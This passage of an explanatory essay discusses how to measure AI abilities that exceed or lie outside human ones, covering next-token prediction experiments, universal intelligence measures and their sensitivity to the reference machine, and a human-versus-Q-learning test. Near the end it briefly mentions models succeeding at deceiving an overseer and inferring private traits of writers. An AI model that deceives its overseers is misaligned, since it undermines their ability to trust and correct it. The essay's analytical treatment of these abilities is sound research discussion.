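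His own answer is that judges should keep learning from the contest. I think this is the weakest part of his proposal. The judge in a generative adversarial network improves because the training program has a record of which picture was real and can use it to correct the judge's mistakes. He also cites programs that guess people's personality or IQ from social networks better than people do, but there too someone could compare the guesses with test results. Without a human reference, something else has to correct the judge. This is possible for mazes, routes and formal proofs, but for a poem or an unformalised proof of a thousand pages, the only available correction comes from another judge, so learning may make the two machines agree without making either of them right.

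A proof checker also can't determine which theorems are worth including in the test. Bloom chose the 68 Erdős problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to discover the statement of a crucial lemma than to prove it. AI models may already be doing some of this work. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that some of the questions in OpenAI's release were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they suspect the model came up with them rather than anyone at the company. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this.

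## Tasks and abilities outside the human range

Unsolved Erdős problems, heavily blurred photographs and very large mazes all involve tasks people can do, made harder than they can manage. AI systems can also do things that people never do at all. A language model, for example, gives a probability to each of about 50,000 possible next tokens in a half-finished sentence. Making a reading exam harder would not test that ability.

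### People as a cloud in a space of behaviours

Hernández-Orallo imagines a space of all possible behaviours, in which agents lie close together if they tend to act alike. He illustrates it with pictures from an image generator that change gradually from a cock into a hen. The birds in the middle don't exist, but each has a definite place between the cock and the hen. A space of behaviours would likewise have places for agents that nobody has met or built. Its dimensions would be abstract traits, like the abilities and personality traits psychologists use to describe people. He wants to describe animals and machines in the same way, as he had argued in his book *The Measure of All Minds* (2017).

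People occupy one region of this space. Hernández-Orallo says they should be drawn as a cloud rather than a single point, because their behaviour varies enormously with age, ability and disability. The cloud can also move, since people who think with the help of AI may behave quite unlike people today. He compares this view of humans to the Copernican revolution, which made the Earth one planet among several instead of the centre of the universe.

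The human trajectory is the part of the space of possible tasks and abilities that people occupy, and existing tests follow it. Many go from easy to hard, like the knowledge rubrics of Zhou and colleagues, which range from elementary school to graduate education. Harder questions continue in the same direction, beyond the abilities of the best people. Tasks that people never do lie off the trajectory, so a test that stays on it can't measure how good a system is at them.

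Suppose the space has only two dimensions, writing coherent text and guessing the next word of other people's text. Human writing ranges from a small child's to a novelist's, but nearly everyone is poor at guessing the next word. A writing test would place GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, below most adults, although it was already better than them at guessing the next word.

### Guessing the next token

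*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which people guessed the next token in random passages from web pages, saw the correct token, and then guessed the one after it. Sixty players made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. GPT-3 got 56% right on the same material. GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, did better than every player.

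Practice didn't help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and their accuracy was still between 26% and 32%.

Tokens are awkward units for people, who don't know where a model splits a word. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the models' lead shrank considerably. They couldn't tell how much of this came from removing the awkward tokens, because the filter also removed many rare names, and models know far better than people how often such names occur. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) raises a similar concern, that language models may do better because they can store more general knowledge, and adds that a good predictor may still be poor at planning. Both are good reasons not to treat the result as evidence of better reasoning, though the models are still better at the task.

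Accuracy counts only the first guess, but developers train models to give good probabilities to all possible tokens. Perplexity is the usual measure of this, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. This equals 3 bits per token, since the base-2 logarithm of 8 is 3.

People can't write down 50,000 probabilities for every token, so Shlegeris and colleagues estimated human perplexity indirectly. They showed 54 people a passage and two possible next tokens, one from the real text and one from a small version of GPT-2. Participants estimated the probability that the first token was the real one, choosing from eleven options between 1% and 99%. By this estimate, people were worse than even small models. The evidence is weaker than in the first game, because people are bad at giving calibrated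 probabilities and some found the scoring hard to understand. But it is much better than the evidence behind an earlier estimate from a commonly cited presentation, which gave humans a perplexity of about 12 and GPT-3 one of 20.5. Those figures would put people well ahead. The human figure came from asking people to rate how human some sentences looked, fitting a curve to the ratings for weak language models, and extending it far beyond the data.

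GPT-2 could predict text better than people who write better than it does, because a writer needs only one reasonable way to continue, while a predictor has to weigh all the ways a stranger might have continued, including dull and badly spelled ones.

Next-token prediction is also easy to measure above the human level. The text itself supplies the right answer, so the test needs no judge, and the same scale applies below and above human performance. Shlegeris and colleagues report that perplexity on a large collection of texts falls from 29.3 for GPT-Neo-125M to 12.5 for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. This is a drop from about 4.9 to 3.6 bits per token, so a program that uses the better model's predictions could compress the same text into about a quarter less space. The scale has a limit because nobody can predict text perfectly, but that limit depends on how predictable the writing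 is, not on how well people can predict it.

### What human tests miss in animals

Some animals also outperform people in particular abilities, as Hernández-Orallo notes. A dog can follow a person's trail by a scent that people can't smell. Clark's nutcracker, a North American bird of the crow family, buries pine seeds in thousands of places each autumn and finds many of them months later. IQ tests have no items for either ability.

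The dog's advantage is largely in its nose, so a person with a good enough chemical sensor might follow the same trail. The bird's advantage is harder to attribute to better senses, because remembering thousands of hiding places is a mental ability by any ordinary definition. People might be good at it too if their winter food depended on it, but nobody can tell from the tests people usually take.

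A test for both birds and people can't begin with written instructions, and its layout can favour some test-takers. Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* (2012) that even a simple square grid favours humans and other animals born with a sense of direction in space. For a blind person or a computer program, the same grid may be an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested.

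### A score over every computable environment

The most ambitious way to avoid favouring human tasks is to include every task. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

They give the agent its goal through rewards, much as a trainer gives treats to a dog that can't understand an explanation. At each step, the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads up, and gets a dollar if it is right. The best guess is always one if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, a good agent eventually notices and changes its guess.

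The agent's score is a sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent.
- μ is an environment, and the sum runs over all computable ones, which means every environment whose rules a program could follow, including those with chance in them.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, so 2^(−K(μ)) halves its weight for every extra bit in its shortest description.

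There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter choose weights that reward agents for following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, as people do when they continue a number series. An agent that expects simple patterns will sometimes lose. For example, a stranger might offer a player twenty $10 notes, one at a time, and shoot any player who accepts the thirteenth. A dim player who happens to refuse that note does better than a clever one who has learned to accept. The rule about the thirteenth note makes this environment longer to describe, so it gets less weight than the same game without that rule.

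Here is the sum for two agents and three environments, with invented numbers:

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Simple learner's reward | Chess program's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing coins | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Small maze | 8 bits | 1/256 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Chess | 20 bits | 1/1,048,576 | 0 | 1 |

The learner scores about 0.02 and the chess program about 0.000001. Legg and Hutter want the learner to score higher. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, but it would have been useless if someone had changed the rules, while the champion would still have been formidable.

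The same weights make the sum a poor measure of how far a system exceeds people. If the learner also became the best chess player in history, its score would rise by only a millionth. A system able to teach itself chess might also improve in many other environments, and those gains might add up, but nobody can calculate the total because K isn't computable. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that this makes it hard to build a practical test from the definition.

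Sampling environments according to their weights doesn't solve the problem either. As Insa-Cabrera and colleagues explain, an environment with a one-bit description would come up half the time, and complicated ones would hardly ever appear. Some of the simplest environments always give the same reward whatever the agent does, so they provide no information about the agent.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring an agent's intelligence by the quality of its decisions across a wide range of environments. However, it argues that Occam's razor does not justify how much weight each environment is given.

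The definition removes humans from the scale. Its upper end is AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every environment consistent with what it has seen and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, since it would also have to calculate K, so it serves only as a theoretical limit.

### How a change of machine can reverse the ranking

The choice of reference machine greatly affects the intelligence score, as Hutter helped to show. Eight years earlier, he and Legg had thought the choice hardly mattered, because switching between reasonable machines changes K by only a small number of bits.

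*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes an environment in which an agent gets the maximum reward forever if it goes left on its first action, and nothing forever if it goes right. With a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, any agent that goes left first scores above 0.999, and any agent that goes right first scores below 0.001, however well it would do in other environments. Whoever sets up the test can check which way an agent goes first and punish that direction, so even AIXI can get a score close to zero.

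The rigged machine doesn't have to be very different from an ordinary one. It reduces the total weight of the other environments to about a thousandth of what it was, the same effect as adding ten bits to the length of each of their programs. Ten bits matter little when K measures the complexity of a long string, but the intelligence score uses K as an exponent, so adding a constant to K multiplies the weights by a constant factor.

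Leike and Hutter also prove a more general result. For any policy a program can follow, even doing nothing at all, some machine makes that policy almost the most intelligent one possible. The proof uses an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the chosen policy, but permanently stops giving rewards after the first departure. If that environment has enough weight, agents that explore get punished for it.

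Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural choices, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine that would exclude them. One could require the chosen machine and some standard machine to simulate each other with short programs, but someone would still have to choose the standard. The mathematician Markus Müller tried to derive a standard from how easily each machine simulates the others, and found that the procedure has no stable result.

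The proof shows what a badly chosen machine can do, but little about a typical choice. In C-test ONE, changing the machine left the models in much the same order, although one item moved by 91 bits. But Hernández-Orallo used those bits as positions on a scale, not as weights. In Legg and Hutter's sum, a shift of that size would take an environment from dominating the score to contributing practically nothing.

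### Twenty people and a simple learning program

Despite these problems, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011, *Comparing humans and AI agents*) built a simplified test from the theory and gave it to 20 people and a machine. The people were doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department. The machine was Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation and updates it after every move.

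Both played on three to nine randomly connected cells. Two other characters, Good and Evil, moved around the cells by repeating a fixed sequence of actions. Good left positive rewards and Evil left negative ones. Players had to work out which character was which and the pattern of their movements. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, so that the symbols wouldn't reveal which character was Evil. The test had seven exercises with 350 moves in total, and a player who moved at random would average zero.

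| | Average reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.237 | 0.150 |
| Q-learning | 0.259 | 0.122 |

The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.506). With 20 tests each, this doesn't show that the two are equally good. The published test statistic implies a margin of about 0.07 either way, so people could be somewhat better or worse. But that margin rules out the large human advantage one would expect from an intelligence test.

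Several details favoured the machine. The researchers set Q-learning's two main parameters by trying 400 combinations in 1,000 sessions each, with 10,000 steps per episode, while people got only a page of instructions. The exercises were also independent, so people had little chance to apply what they learned in one to the next.

Both people and the Q-learning program tended to score lower when the movements of Good and Evil were harder to compress. The correlation was only −0.26 for people and −0.44 for Q-learning, so complexity calculated from the environment explained about 7% of the variation in people's rewards and 20% of the variation in the program's.

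Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the test was probably not general enough, partly because they didn't consider Q-learning very intelligent. This argument is awkward for people who want to stop using humans as the yardstick. If the only reason to reject a universal test is that a simple program scores the same as people, then human performance is still the standard for judging the test.

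They also had better reasons. Weights that favour short descriptions produce small worlds where nothing responds to the player. In their 2012 paper, they add that these worlds were small and regular enough for Q-learning to list many of the possible situations in its table. A more modest reading is that people and Q-learning are about equally good at finding rewards in tiny, repetitive worlds within a few hundred moves. That may well be true, and it is surprising only if the score is taken as a measure of intelligence.

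To remedy this, the group proposed filling the environments with other agents. Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, studied what happens when learning programs cooperate and compete with agents of different degrees of intelligence. The tasks become richer, but their difficulty depends on the other agents, so the scale is norm-referenced again, this time relative to a population of programs rather than people.

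### Does anyone need these scores?

Nearly all computable environments interest no one. A hospital buying a diagnostic system doesn't care how well the system follows Good and Evil around nine coloured squares. Testing costs money, and if Kulveit and colleagues are right that benchmarks steer research, a leaderboard of pointless tasks could lead developers to work on getting better at them. On this view, staying near human life is not a defect in human tests, because that is where people will use the systems.

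This is a strong argument against giving every environment a place in the score, but a much weaker one against testing a particular task that people don't do, because a task's importance isn't always obvious. Nobody would pay a person to guess the next token of random web pages, but developers train language models on this task, and the models' more useful abilities depend on that training. Hernández-Orallo notes that perplexity correlates with human judges' ratings of conversational systems, although developers still treat those ratings as the real measure.

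An ability can also matter for safety without being useful to the person who runs the system. Guessing an anonymous writer's age, home town or state of mind helps a model predict the next word of their message. A model that predicts well may therefore infer things about the writer that no human reader would notice. The writer would have good reason to care about this ability, but a reading test made for people would miss it because it only measures whether the reader understands the message.

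Shlegeris and colleagues draw a related lesson for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Researchers who examine how a model processes a passage should expect it to have picked up more about the text than they have. The paper cites an argument that models may become easier to interpret as they approach human level and then harder again as they pass it. If that is right, a model's level on the task it was trained for matters, and even small models passed people at that task years ago. A researcher who judged the models' level by their exam results would have expected them to become harder to interpret much later.

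But any untested ability might matter, so that possibility can't justify a particular test. A better reason would be evidence that systems differ in the ability and that the difference predicts something people care about, such as errors in use or success at deceiving an overseer. The General Scales study already applies the prediction requirement to human abilities by checking whether demand levels predict success on new items.

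Finding abilities that nobody has named is harder, because no one can write a rubric for them. Hernández-Orallo's proposed space of behaviours could be a starting point. In it, a machine judge chooses the situations that best tell two systems apart, and its success is used to measure how different they are. If the judge can distinguish two systems with the same ability profile, the profile has left something out. Judging every pair among 100 systems would take 4,950 comparisons, though he notes that a sample of pairs might be enough. The judge may find only a difference in tone or punctuation, so someone would still have to check whether the difference predicts anything else.

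Next-token prediction is easy to justify by this standard, because it takes almost no effort to measure and its link to other abilities is well established. A universal test score will be much harder to justify until someone shows that it predicts how systems behave outside the test.
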